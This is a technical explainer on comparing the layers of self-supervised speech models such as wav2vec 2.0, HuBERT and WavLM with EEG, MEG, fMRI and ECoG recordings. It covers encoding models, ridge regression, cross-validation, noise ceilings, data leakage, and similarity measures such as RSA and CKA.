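# Predicting Brain Responses from the Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Models

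## What are self-supervised speech models, and how are they compared with the brain?

Self-supervised speech models are neural networks that learn from recordings of speech without transcripts or other labels. During training, the network has to predict what belongs in short hidden stretches of each recording from the sound around them. The best-known models are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Engineers built them for speech recognition and related tasks, but since the early 2020s neuroscientists have also used them to predict how the brain responds to speech.

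In the basic experiment, a person listens to a recording while electrodes or a scanner measure their brain activity, and a network receives the same recording as input. The network processes the sound in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. For every layer, researchers fit a regression that predicts the person's brain activity from those numbers, then test it on data left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the layer's prediction score. A layer profile is a plot of these scores against layer depth.

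Alickovic, Dorszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting EEG Responses to Attended Speech via Deep Neural Networks for Speech*, ran this experiment with 17 Danish listeners and 64 scalp electrodes. Two audiobooks played at once from loudspeakers to the left and right, and the listeners attended to one of them. With a HuBERT model trained on English speech, the average score was 0.051 at layer 1, 0.054 at layer 5 and 0.050 at layer 12, compared with 0.042 for the best set of conventional acoustic features. These correlations are small because scalp recordings are noisy. The differences between layers are even smaller, but layers 1 to 5 as a group scored significantly higher than layers 6 to 12.

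More recent work has found other layer profiles. In *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) predicted brain responses best from intermediate layers. They used a different network, electrodes placed directly on the brain, and a more flexible mapping than linear regression. Any of these differences could change which layers predict best.

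### One second of speech in wav2vec 2.0

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that HuBERT and WavLM later kept with small changes. One second of speech, sampled at the usual rate of 16 kHz, is a list of 16,000 numbers, which first goes through seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of short filters along its input and outputs one number per filter at each position. The filters move five samples at a time in the first layer and two steps at a time in the other six, so together the layers shorten the signal by a factor of 5 × 2⁶ = 320. This produces frames 20 ms apart, each with 512 numbers that summarise 25 ms of sound. One second yields 49 frames because the last 25 ms window has to fit inside the recording, but papers usually round this to 50 frames a second.

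A linear step then widens each frame to 768 numbers, and one more convolution, which spans 128 frames (about 2.6 seconds), adds information about the order of the frames. Layer 0, the input to the first transformer block, can therefore carry some information from well outside a frame's own 25 ms.

Twelve transformer blocks follow. Each block updates every frame with information from the other frames, through an operation called self-attention. For frame $i$ the block computes three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$; it compares the query with the keys of all frames, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

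$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in each key vector. The weights depend on the sound, so a frame half a second away can get a large weight while the immediate neighbours get very little.

Each layer describes the second of speech with 49 frames of 768 numbers, or 37,632 numbers in total. Layers 0 to 12 together give close to half a million numbers, which are the input to the regressions. A larger version of the model has 24 blocks and 1,024 numbers per frame, but many brain studies use the 12-block "base" version.

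Self-attention runs in both directions in time, so a model can use sound that a listener would not yet have heard. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* (Orhan, Boubenec and King, 2025) demonstrated this with tone sequences that switch from random to repeating. A listener cannot detect the switch until the pattern starts to repeat. The ordinary wav2vec 2.0 model detected it at the first tone of the pattern because its input already included the later repetitions. When Orhan and colleagues removed the model's access to future sound, its prediction error fell only during the second repetition, as expected of a listener.

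How much sound the network can use also depends on the context window, the length of audio it receives when it computes a representation. Researchers choose this length. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), for example, used a 16-second window and moved it along the recording in steps of 0.1 seconds.

### What the networks learn to predict

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their training targets.

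For wav2vec 2.0, training hides about 49% of the frames, in spans that last 299 ms on average. A single learned vector takes the place of every hidden frame. A separate module quantises the original frames, which means that it replaces each one with an entry from a limited inventory. It does so by choosing one of 320 entries from each of two lists, so there are 102,400 possible combinations. The network's task is to pick the true quantised frame out of a line-up that also contains 100 distractors. If $c_t$ is the network's output at hidden frame $t$ and $q_t$ is the true target, the loss is

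$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $\kappa$ is a constant that Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The loss is low when the output points in the same direction as the true target and away from the distractors. All the distractors come from other hidden frames of the same utterance. They normally share its speaker and background noise, so information about the voice alone does little to single out the right answer.

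Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, turned the line-up into a classification task. Before training, they sorted frames into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors, and used the cluster numbers as labels. The network learned to predict the labels of hidden frames. The first round used 100 clusters based on MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), a standard summary of the sound spectrum. For the second round, Hsu and colleagues sorted the output of the first model's sixth transformer layer into 500 clusters and trained again on the new labels. The labels are crude, especially at first, but Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels are enough to make the network learn how sounds follow one another.

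HuBERT predicts labels fixed beforehand in a separate step, while wav2vec 2.0 learns its targets during training. The published models also differ in other respects, such as the number of training steps, so a difference between their layers may not come from the targets. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) removes some of these other differences by training both kinds of model from scratch in the same base-sized configuration, with 200,000 steps each for wav2vec 2.0 and second-round HuBERT.

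WavLM keeps HuBERT's labels but makes the input harder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, mixed other sound into 20% of the training utterances, over less than half of each utterance's length. The labels still come from the clean original, so the network has to separate the main speaker from the interference as well as predict the labels of the masked parts. For the base model, the added sound is always another utterance. The training audio for the Base+ and Large models also includes background noise, in about one in ten of the mixed cases, and totals 94,000 hours instead of 960. Mixing lowered the base model's error rate on diarization, the task of working out who spoke when, from 6.03% to 4.55%. HuBERT's error rate was 5.88%.

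Brain studies often include a fourth model, Whisper, for comparison. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts. Whisper is not self-supervised, because it learns from the transcripts which differences between sounds matter. Its encoder receives 30 seconds of audio as a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time, and outputs one frame every 20 ms. Its decoder then produces the text, one piece of a word at a time.

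Researchers who predict brain activity normally use only the encoder. Its frames are aligned in time with the sound, like those of wav2vec 2.0, whereas the decoder's output follows the text and has no fixed rate. Ciferri and colleagues, for instance, passed 2.2-second clips through the encoder of a small Whisper model, without training it further, and got 110 frames per clip.

Comparing Whisper with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT does not isolate the effect of training on transcripts, because Whisper also learned from about 700 times as much audio as the base versions of those models, and in many more languages.

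### From layers to brain activity

A regression that predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus is called an encoding model. (A decoding model goes the other way and reconstructs or classifies the stimulus from brain activity.) Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, write the simplest version as a weighted sum:

$$\text{activity}(t) = \sum_i w_i \, \text{feature}_i(t) + \text{error}(t)$$

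EEG studies usually add several time lags, because the brain responds some time after the sound. The features can be anything a researcher can compute from the stimulus. Older studies used the loudness envelope, the spectrogram or a list of the phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words). With a speech model, the features are the 768 numbers that one layer produces for each frame.

One advantage of encoding models is that participants can listen to ordinary stories. A traditional experiment contrasts two conditions, such as words and nonsense words, and needs many separate trials for each question. With an encoding model, researchers can use one long recording to test many sets of features, including every layer of a network.

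The weighted sum is deliberately simple. Holdgraf and colleagues point out that a linear model could predict the responses of auditory nerve fibres from the raw sound wave, but would do much worse in auditory cortex, because the brain has transformed the signal in non-linear ways before it arrives there. To predict cortical responses with a linear model, the features must therefore already be non-linear transformations of the sound. If the regression has the same form for every layer, a layer that scores higher has features that are more directly related to the brain signal.

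A more flexible mapping weakens that inference. Ciferri and colleagues put a small recurrent network between Whisper and the brain data, and it predicted the recordings better than linear regression from the same layer. But such a network can transform the layer's features itself, which makes it harder to tell how much of the score is due to the layer.

Some researchers compare models with the brain without fitting a regression. In *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of 12 audio language models with EEG recordings. One of their measures tested whether moments with similar activity in the model also had similar activity in the brain. The best-matching layer depended on the measure of similarity.

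### What the recordings contain

Studies of this kind use four main recording methods: electroencephalography (EEG), magnetoencephalography (MEG), functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and electrocorticography (ECoG). The table's information on EEG, MEG and fMRI comes from Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*. The table also draws on Burle, Spieser and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG*, for the spatial resolution of EEG, and on *Decoding Inner Speech Using Electrocorticography* for ECoG.

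| Method | What it records | Resolution in time | Resolution in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp from tens of thousands of neurons that are active together | Milliseconds | About 5 to 9 cm |
| MEG | The magnetic fields that the same activity produces outside the head | Milliseconds | A few centimetres |
| ECoG | Voltages from electrodes on the surface of the brain | Milliseconds | Millimetres |
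| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | About 1 second | A few millimetres |

ECoG seems the best method in theory, but it requires surgery. Surgeons implant the electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, so researchers can record only from the areas that the treatment requires. The standard grids are also coarser than the method allows. *Decoding Movement From Electrocorticographic Activity* gives a usual electrode spacing of 1 cm and a physical limit of roughly 1.25 mm.

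fMRI covers the whole brain but is slow. According to Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a typical scan of the whole brain takes one to four seconds. In that time a speech model produces between 50 and 200 frames, which the analysis has to reduce to a single value for each point in the brain.

EEG is fast enough to follow individual speech sounds, but it is poor at locating the brain activity it records. Currents from the cortex spread as they pass through fluid, skull and skin, and the skull in particular blurs them. Each electrode therefore records a weighted sum of activity from many areas. An electrode above the ear measures the auditory cortex beneath it less directly than an ECoG electrode would.

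The mixing also distorts timing. Burle and colleagues simulated two sources 6 cm apart, one peaking at 100 ms and the other at 250 ms. At the electrodes above them, the first peak appeared 44 ms too late and the second 33 ms too early, so the 150 ms gap shrank to 73 ms. A standard correction, the surface Laplacian, which estimates local current flow from the differences between neighbouring electrodes, brought the gap back to 144 ms. In a second simulation, they changed only the strength of one source, and the peaks on the scalp still shifted in time.

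Suppose one area responds to simple acoustic properties and another to words, and a different layer best predicts each. With ECoG or fMRI, the two areas can have separate layer profiles. At a scalp electrode their responses mix, which gives a single profile, and the area that contributes more to the voltage has more influence on where the peak falls.

### Two uses of the comparison

The same experiment can serve two questions. The first is how the brain processes speech. Researchers asking this treat each network as a hypothesis about the brain and look for the one that predicts brain responses best. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared 19 networks with fMRI recordings of people listening to everyday sounds. Networks trained on speech in background noise predicted responses in the auditory cortex better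 than networks trained on speech in quiet. The researchers took this as a sign that the need to hear in noise may have shaped the auditory system.

The other question is what the network represents. Oota and colleagues list interpreting neural networks among the uses of brain recordings, and it is the main concern here. Nobody assigned a meaning to the 768 numbers in a layer of wav2vec 2.0. Researchers can compare them with brain activity, which comes from a system that understands speech, but brain activity is itself only partly understood. A good prediction score shows that a layer and a recording share some information about the stimulus. It does not show which information they share or whether the network uses it. Williams and Henson similarly warn that being able to decode something from brain activity does not imply that the brain uses it.

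## How is a layer's match with EEG measured?

Most EEG studies of speech models measure the match with a temporal response function (TRF), a regression that predicts the EEG at each moment from the features of the sound over the previous few hundred milliseconds. Anderson, Davis and Lalor (2024) describe the procedure in detail in *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*. They used the layers of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to predict existing 128-electrode EEG recordings of 19 people listening to about an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*.

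### Preparing the features and the EEG

Researchers first run the audio through the network and save each layer's output. Anderson and colleagues wanted the network to use only sound that the listener had already heard, so they gave it at most the last 30 seconds of audio and kept only the frames for the final 125 ms. They then moved the window forward by 125 ms and repeated the process. A frame at the start of the final 125 ms can still draw on up to 125 ms of later sound. This method adds computing time because every second of audio passes through the network up to 240 times.

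Next, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each frame to 10 numbers, from 512 in the version of Whisper they used for most of their analyses and 768 in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. PCA finds the directions along which a layer's output varies most, and a frame's positions along the first ten replace the original numbers. Anderson and colleagues calculated the directions separately for each layer, from a different set of audiobooks read by seven men and seven women.

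The features and the EEG must also have the same sampling rate. The networks produce 50 frames a second and the EEG equipment recorded 512 samples a second, so Anderson and colleagues converted both to 32. Before that, they filtered the EEG to keep only fluctuations between 0.5 and 8 Hz. According to *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021), most of the EEG response to natural speech lies in this range. The filter has to come first because a signal with 32 samples a second cannot represent fluctuations faster than 16 Hz, which would otherwise appear as false slow ones. In their experiment with two competing audiobooks, Alickovic and colleagues kept fluctuations between 1 and 10 Hz and used 100 samples a second.

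### Fitting the regression

To allow for the brain's delay, which may differ between features, the regression includes several copies of every feature, each shifted by a different time lag. Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, set out the standard version and released software for it. For a layer with $F$ features, the model is

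$$y_n(t) = \sum_{f=1}^{F} \sum_{\tau} w_n(f, \tau)\, x_f(t - \tau) + \varepsilon_n(t)$$

Here $y_n(t)$ is the EEG at electrode $n$ and time $t$, $x_f(t-\tau)$ is the value of feature $f$ $\tau$ earlier, and $\varepsilon_n(t)$ is the part of the EEG the model doesn't explain. The weights $w_n(f,\tau)$ make up the TRF. A weight at a lag of 100 ms is the change in the EEG 100 ms after the feature rises by one unit, if everything else in the model stays the same.

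To find the weights for all electrodes at once, researchers put the data into matrices and use ridge regression:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

$X$ holds the lagged features, with one row for each of the $T$ time points and one column for each combination of feature and lag, which makes $F \times L$ columns for $F$ features and $L$ lags. $Y$ holds the EEG, with $T$ rows and one column per electrode. $X^\top$ is the transpose of $X$. $X^\top X$ measures how the lagged features vary together, and $X^\top Y$ measures how they vary with the EEG. $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $W$ contains the weights, with one column per electrode.

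The researcher chooses the value of the remaining symbol, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula is ordinary least squares, which works badly for speech. Sound changes gradually, so features at neighbouring lags are nearly the same. Many sets of weights then fit the data about equally well, and a little noise can determine which set fits best. A positive $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which makes the solution more stable.

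How much it changes the solution depends on the data. Suppose the lagged features vary along a number of independent directions, and $d_j^2$ is the sum of their squared values along direction $j$. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate for that direction by

$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + \lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1,000, the estimate for a direction with $d_j^2 = 10{,}000$ shrinks to 91% of its original size, and the estimate for one with $d_j^2 = 100$ shrinks to 9%. The estimates shrink most in directions where the features hardly vary, and those estimates are also the noisiest.

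The number of weights grows quickly because each feature needs one weight per lag. *Emergence of the cortical encoding of phonetic features* describes lags of 0 to 400 ms as largely sufficient for adults listening to a single speaker. At 100 Hz, this window contains 41 lags, 10 ms apart. A full layer of 768 features then needs 768 × 41 = 31,488 weights per electrode, and $X^\top X$ has almost a billion entries. Anderson and colleagues used lags from 0 to 750 ms, but at 32 Hz that is only 25 lags, so their 10 components needed 10 × 25 = 250 weights. This is in the usual range for EEG, since the two conventional models in *The effects of data quantity on performance of temporal response function analyses* have 234 and 696 weights.

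Alickovic and colleagues had 32 trials of 59 seconds from each listener, which makes 188,800 samples at 100 Hz. After filtering, neighbouring samples are almost identical, so far fewer of them are independent. A signal in a band 9 Hz wide has at most about 18 independent values a second, which gives at most about 34,000 for the whole recording, barely more than one per weight for a model with 31,488 weights. Alickovic and colleagues do not state their lags or whether they reduced the features, so their own model may have been smaller. By the same estimate, Anderson and colleagues had almost 200 independent values per weight.

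### Choosing λ and calculating the score

If researchers chose $\lambda$ on the same data that provide the final score, they would tend to pick a value that happens to suit the noise in those data. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing $\lambda$ on separate data. The story in Anderson and colleagues' data was split into 20 runs of about three minutes each. They fitted the regression to 18 runs with each of seven values of $\lambda$, spaced by factors of ten from 0.1 to 100,000. They kept the value that gave the highest score on the 19th run, averaged over all electrodes, and used the corresponding weights to predict the 20th, the test run. They then rotated the runs and repeated the procedure until each had been the test run once.

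The score for one electrode and one test run is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the recorded EEG. This correlation does not depend on the overall size of the prediction, so shrinkage from $\lambda$ does not directly lower it. Anderson and colleagues averaged the correlations over the 20 test runs and, for most comparisons, over the scalp.

In their 2016 toolbox paper, Crosse and colleagues consider it legitimate to report the score from the same runs used to choose $\lambda$, because the choice rests on an average over many runs. The 2021 guide by Crosse and colleagues advises researchers to hold back a test set until the end. The two approaches probably give similar scores when researchers choose only $\lambda$, but the difference can grow when they also use the same runs to choose the lags, the number of components and the layer.

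### How high can a score be?

Squaring the correlation between predicted and recorded EEG gives the share of the EEG's variance that the prediction explains, after the best rescaling. HuBERT's layer 5 had an average correlation of 0.054 in Alickovic and colleagues' study, which corresponds to 0.054² = 0.0029, or about 0.3% of the variance. Part of the other 99.7% comes from brain activity unrelated to the speech and from muscles, eye movements and the equipment, which no model of the speech could predict.

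A noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score that any model could reach. If the response to the speech has variance $\sigma_s^2$ and everything else in the recording has variance $\sigma_e^2$, a perfect prediction of the response would have a correlation of

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

with the recorded EEG. In the 2021 guide, Crosse and colleagues simulated EEG with signal-to-noise ratios between −20 and −50 decibels. At −20 decibels, the noise has 100 times the power of the response, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.1. A score of 0.054 would then be just over half the highest possible correlation and about 30% of the variance that a model could explain. At −30 decibels, the ceiling would be only 0.03.

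To estimate the ceiling in real data, researchers can play the same passage twice. The response should be the same both times while the noise differs, so the two recordings should correlate at $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. The square root of this correlation is the ceiling. People may listen less attentively the second time, which lowers the estimate. Many story experiments have no repetitions. Researchers can instead compare listeners who heard the same story, but this leaves out any part of the response that is particular to one person.

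Both Anderson and colleagues and Alickovic and colleagues report plain correlations. Alickovic and colleagues also divided each layer's squared score by that of the best acoustic features. Layer 5 averaged 0.054 and the acoustic features averaged 0.042, which gives a ratio of about 1.65. This ratio shows how much the network improves on simple acoustics, but not how much room for improvement is left.

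An electrode's noise ceiling is the same for every layer, so dividing by it does not change the shape of that electrode's layer profile. Dividing by the ceiling is more useful for comparing electrodes, listeners or recording methods with different amounts of noise.

### Could the score be due to chance?

Small correlations can be reliable if there are enough data. With 34,000 independent values, chance correlations would typically be around $1/\sqrt{34{,}000} \approx 0.005$, a tenth of 0.054. The true number of independent values is smaller, because most of the power in EEG lies at the low end of the band. But even a quarter of 34,000 would give chance correlations of only about 0.011.

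The standard significance test for a correlation assumes that samples are independent, which makes it far too lenient for EEG. The 2021 guide recommends comparing the score with a null distribution, a set of scores from data in which the relation between speech and EEG is broken. One way to get these scores is to pair the EEG from one trial with the speech from another. This requires many trials, because ten trials allow at most 100 pairings.

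When there are only a few long trials, researchers can instead shift one of the two signals by a random amount of time and move the part that runs past the end to the beginning. This breaks the alignment between the signals while keeping them as smooth as before. The p-value is the proportion of shifted scores that are at least as high as the real one. Crosse and colleagues mention two weaknesses. The join between the old end and the old beginning can create an artificial jump. And if every trial starts with a burst of brain activity, the shift also misaligns that burst with the start of the speech, so a general reaction to the onset of sound can be mistaken for a response to the particular speech.

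These tests show whether a layer predicts the EEG at all. In most studies nearly every layer does, so the more interesting question is whether one layer predicts it better than another. To find out, researchers can compare two layers within each listener and test whether the difference is consistent across listeners. Much of the noise is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so a small difference between layers can be significant even when the scores vary widely between listeners.

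Anderson and colleagues used signed-rank tests of this kind across the 19 listeners and corrected for the number of layers. They also calculated the rank correlation between depth and score for each listener and tested whether these correlations differed from zero. The second test replaces many comparisons with one, but it can miss a pattern in which scores rise and then fall with depth.

Alickovic and colleagues compared HuBERT with acoustic features in a t-test that treated the 64 electrodes as independent observations, although nearby electrodes record much the same activity. The test also provides little evidence about whether the difference would hold in other listeners. In a second comparison in the same study, they used listeners as the units. They predicted the EEG from each of the two voices and guessed that the person was attending to the voice whose prediction scored higher. The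 guess was right in 79% of cases with HuBERT's layer 5 and in 75% with the best acoustic features, a significant difference across the 17 listeners (p = 0.032).

### Leakage between training and test data

Held-out data are only useful if they are separate from the training data. Randomly assigning individual samples of a recording to the training and test sets does not separate them enough. At 100 Hz, most test samples would be only 10 ms from a training sample, with almost the same EEG, including the noise. The features would also be almost the same, because successive rows of $X$ share 40 of their 41 time points. A regression with thousands of weights could fit the noise around each moment and reproduce it in the test set, which would raise the score even if the EEG had no relation to the speech.

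This kind of leakage may not affect all layers equally. It should be worst for features that change slowly and differ between passages, because such features indicate which part of the recording a sample comes from.

Keeping long stretches of the recording together reduces the overlap between training and test data. Anderson and colleagues assigned whole runs to training, tuning or testing. *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition* divided each continuous MEG recording into four segments and used different segments for fitting, validation and testing. A gap between training and test stretches, at least as long as the longest lag, removes the remaining overlap in the lagged features. The context window can create more overlap. With 30 seconds of context, the features at the start of a test stretch still depend on audio from the training stretch before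 it.

Researchers also have to choose the length of the segments they divide the data into for fitting. Bialas and Lalor (2025), in *Appropriate data segmentation improves speech encoding models*, tested lengths from 1 to 120 seconds when predicting EEG from the sound spectrum, using the same *Old Man and the Sea* recordings as Anderson and colleagues. Segments of 5 to 15 seconds worked best. Shortening them from 120 to 10 seconds raised the scores by 10 to 15% on average, although one listener's score fell by 10%. The gain was largest for the model with the most features (16 frequency bands).

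Their explanation is that EEG is non-stationary (its statistical properties change over time), while the regression assumes these properties are constant. Over ten seconds, the properties change little. In simulations, shorter segments improved the predictions only when the noise was strong and non-stationary, and made them worse when the noise was stationary.

Some of the effect may have a simpler cause. The method averages $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ over the segments. If there are $K$ segments of equal length, then apart from small effects at the edges, the averages are just the totals for all the training data divided by $K$:

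$$W = \left(\tfrac{1}{K}X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \tfrac{1}{K}X^\top Y = (X^\top X + K\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Cutting the data into more segments thus has much the same effect as using a larger $\lambda$. This would explain why the best $\lambda$ fell as the segments got shorter, though Bialas and Lalor attribute the fall to a stabilising effect of averaging. Segment length can also affect the scoring. If each segment gets its own correlation, a burst of muscle noise can spoil the score for a whole two-minute segment, but only one of the twelve scores if those two minutes are split into ten-second segments. Scores from studies with different segment lengths are therefore hard to compare.

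Short segments can also bring back some leakage. If researchers assign ten-second segments to five folds at random, nearly every test segment has a training segment next to it. They can avoid this by fitting on short segments but assigning whole runs to the training or test set.

### Choices that can favour some layers

Correlations often differ between layers by only a few thousandths, so ordinary analysis choices could change which layer scores highest.

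A layer's measured match with EEG depends partly on the number of principal components used. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not they are related to brain activity. If ten components capture 80% of the variance in one layer and 40% in another, the second layer loses more information before the regression. Anderson and colleagues call their choice of ten arbitrary, but in a check with Whisper, 20 or 40 components brought diminishing returns. Keeping all the features can instead benefit a layer with useful information in many directions, but only if there are enough data to estimate the weights.

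The context window matters most for layers that combine information over long stretches of speech. When Anderson and colleagues limited the context to half a second, the average score for Whisper's last layer was 0.051. Ten seconds of context raised it to 0.056, or about a fifth more explained variance, and 30 seconds did not raise it further. This increase of 0.005 is larger than the difference between the best and the last HuBERT layer in Alickovic and colleagues' study, so a short window could hide an advantage of deep layers.

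Filtering the EEG can also favour some layers over others. Anderson and colleagues chose the band from 0.5 to 8 Hz to emphasise the slow activity that researchers associate with speech sounds and words. This filter removes fast responses to acoustic detail, so layers that represent this detail have less EEG activity to predict.

The range of lags has a similar effect. When Anderson and colleagues fitted the regression with one lag at a time, the loudness envelope predicted the EEG best at 31 ms and the last layer of Whisper at 63 ms. Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, predicted it best at 406 ms. A window that ends at 200 or 400 ms would miss that peak and any similarly late peak for the deeper layers of a speech model.

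If all layers share one value of $\lambda$, the penalty can be too strong for some and too weak for others. If the numbers in one layer are ten times as large as in another, its $d_j^2$ values are a hundred times as large, and the same $\lambda$ shrinks its estimates far less. Standardising every feature to the same variance removes this difference in scale, but layers can still differ in whether their variance is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. Crosse and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ separately for each set of features. When a model combines several sets, they suggest banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own $\lambda$.

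Picking the best layer on the test data inflates its score. Suppose all 13 layers of a base model were equally good, and their measured scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. The highest score would then be about 0.0033 above the true value on average. The actual bias is smaller, because real layers all predict the same EEG and their errors are therefore correlated. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on some runs or listeners and reporting its score on others. Reporting every layer's score also helps, because a single high point between two low neighbours is more likely to be noise than a broad peak is.

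### Reconstructing the speech from the EEG

A decoding model, or decoder, estimates each moment of a speech feature from the EEG at all electrodes in the few hundred milliseconds that follow:

$$\hat{x}(t) = \sum_{n} \sum_{\tau} g_n(\tau)\, y_n(t + \tau)$$

Here $\hat{x}(t)$ is the reconstructed feature and $g_n(\tau)$ is the weight of electrode $n$ at lag $\tau$. The solution has the same form as before, $G = (R^\top R + \lambda I)^{-1} R^\top x$, where $R$ contains the lagged EEG and $x$ is the true feature. With 64 electrodes and 41 lags, each feature has 2,624 weights.

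Decoders usually reach much higher correlations than encoding models. Crosse and colleagues give two reasons in the toolbox paper. A decoder combines all the electrodes and can give noisy ones little weight, while an encoding model predicts each electrode separately. A decoder also predicts the speech itself, which the experimenter knows exactly, whereas an encoding model predicts a noisy recording. This makes decoders a good check on data quality, and they suggest reconstructing the loudness envelope before any more ambitious analysis.

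Decoders are less suitable than encoding models for comparing layers. Encoding models all predict the same recorded EEG, but decoders for layers 3 and 10 reconstruct different features, and one layer's features may be easier to reconstruct, for example because they change more slowly. A decoder can also reconstruct a feature that the brain does not represent, if that feature is correlated with one the brain does represent. Its weights are hard to interpret too, since an electrode may get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise at another.

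### Comparing without a regression

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests, without any fitted weights, whether moments that are alike in the network are also alike in the brain. Let $u_i$ be the list of voltages at all electrodes at moment $i$. For every pair of moments, the analysis calculates a distance:

$$D(i,j) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(u_i, u_j)$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of moments in a sentence, first in the EEG and then in the layer's features. This produces two lists of distances, each with 4,950 entries for a sentence with 100 moments. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists. The correlation can be Pearson, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman, which uses only their rank order.

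Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of moments. If $U$ is the EEG with one row per moment and $V$ the layer's features, the linear version starts from the matrices $K = UU^\top$ and $L = VV^\top$. Their entries are large for pairs of moments with similar activity. After centring, which subtracts the average over time from every feature and gives $K_c$ and $L_c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_c L_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_c K_c)\, \mathrm{tr}(L_c L_c)}}$$

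where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

The numerator of linear CKA equals, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every electrode and every feature, so directions with large variance dominate the score. A regression can instead give a large weight to a small part of the layer that predicts the EEG well. A layer can therefore score well in the regression and badly in CKA if the relevant information makes up only a small part of its variance.

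In a January 2026 study of 12 audio language models, Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. Each model connects an audio encoder to a text language model, and the study used the language model's layers. One dataset had EEG from 49 people who listened to 84 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The other was the *Old Man and the Sea* data again, with 736 sentences. They reduced both the EEG and the layers to 20 principal components and calculated eight measures for each sentence. The table shows which model had the highest score at its best layer.

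| Measure | Best model, *Alice* | Best model, *Old Man and the Sea* |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson RSA | Audio-Flamingo-3 (0.286) | Audio-Flamingo-3 (0.245) |
| Spearman RSA | GLM-4-Voice (0.203) | GLM-4-Voice (0.177) |
| Kendall's τ (another rank correlation of distances) | Granite-Speech (0.139) | GLM-4-Voice (0.119) |
| Distance correlation (also detects non-linear relations) | Ultravox 8B (0.472) | Ultravox 8B (0.570) |
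| RV coefficient | Ultravox 8B (0.281) | Ultravox 8B (0.346) |
| Linear CKA | Ultravox 8B (0.281) | Ultravox 8B (0.346) |
| CKA with a non-linear kernel | Ultravox 8B (0.399) | Ultravox 8B (0.466) |
| Mutual information, estimated from a correlation | Llama-Omni (0.027) | Ultravox 8B (0.027) |

Ultravox 8B ranked first on most of the measures in the lower half of the table but had the lowest Spearman RSA of all 12 models in both datasets. The best layer also depended on the measure. In the *Alice* data, Llama-Omni's Kendall's τ peaked at layer 3, its Spearman RSA at layer 16 and its distance correlation at layer 30. For MiniCPM-o, Spearman RSA peaked around layer 6 and non-linear CKA around layer 21.

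Two of the eight measures, the RV coefficient and linear CKA, are mathematically the same when the data are centred, and their scores are identical for every model. A weakness of the mutual information estimate is that it pairs the first component of the EEG with the first component of the layer, the second with the second, and so on, although nothing ensures that these components correspond.

Some of the disagreement between models may also come from differences in how many tokens they produce per second. Yang and colleagues resampled the EEG to match the number of audio tokens that a model produces for a sentence. Distance correlation and CKA tend to come out too high when there are few time points compared with the number of features, so a model with fewer tokens per second could score higher on these measures. RSA has no such obvious bias towards short sequences, but it is still affected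 by timing, because the analysis compares each token with the EEG at the same moment and doesn't allow for the delay in the brain's response.

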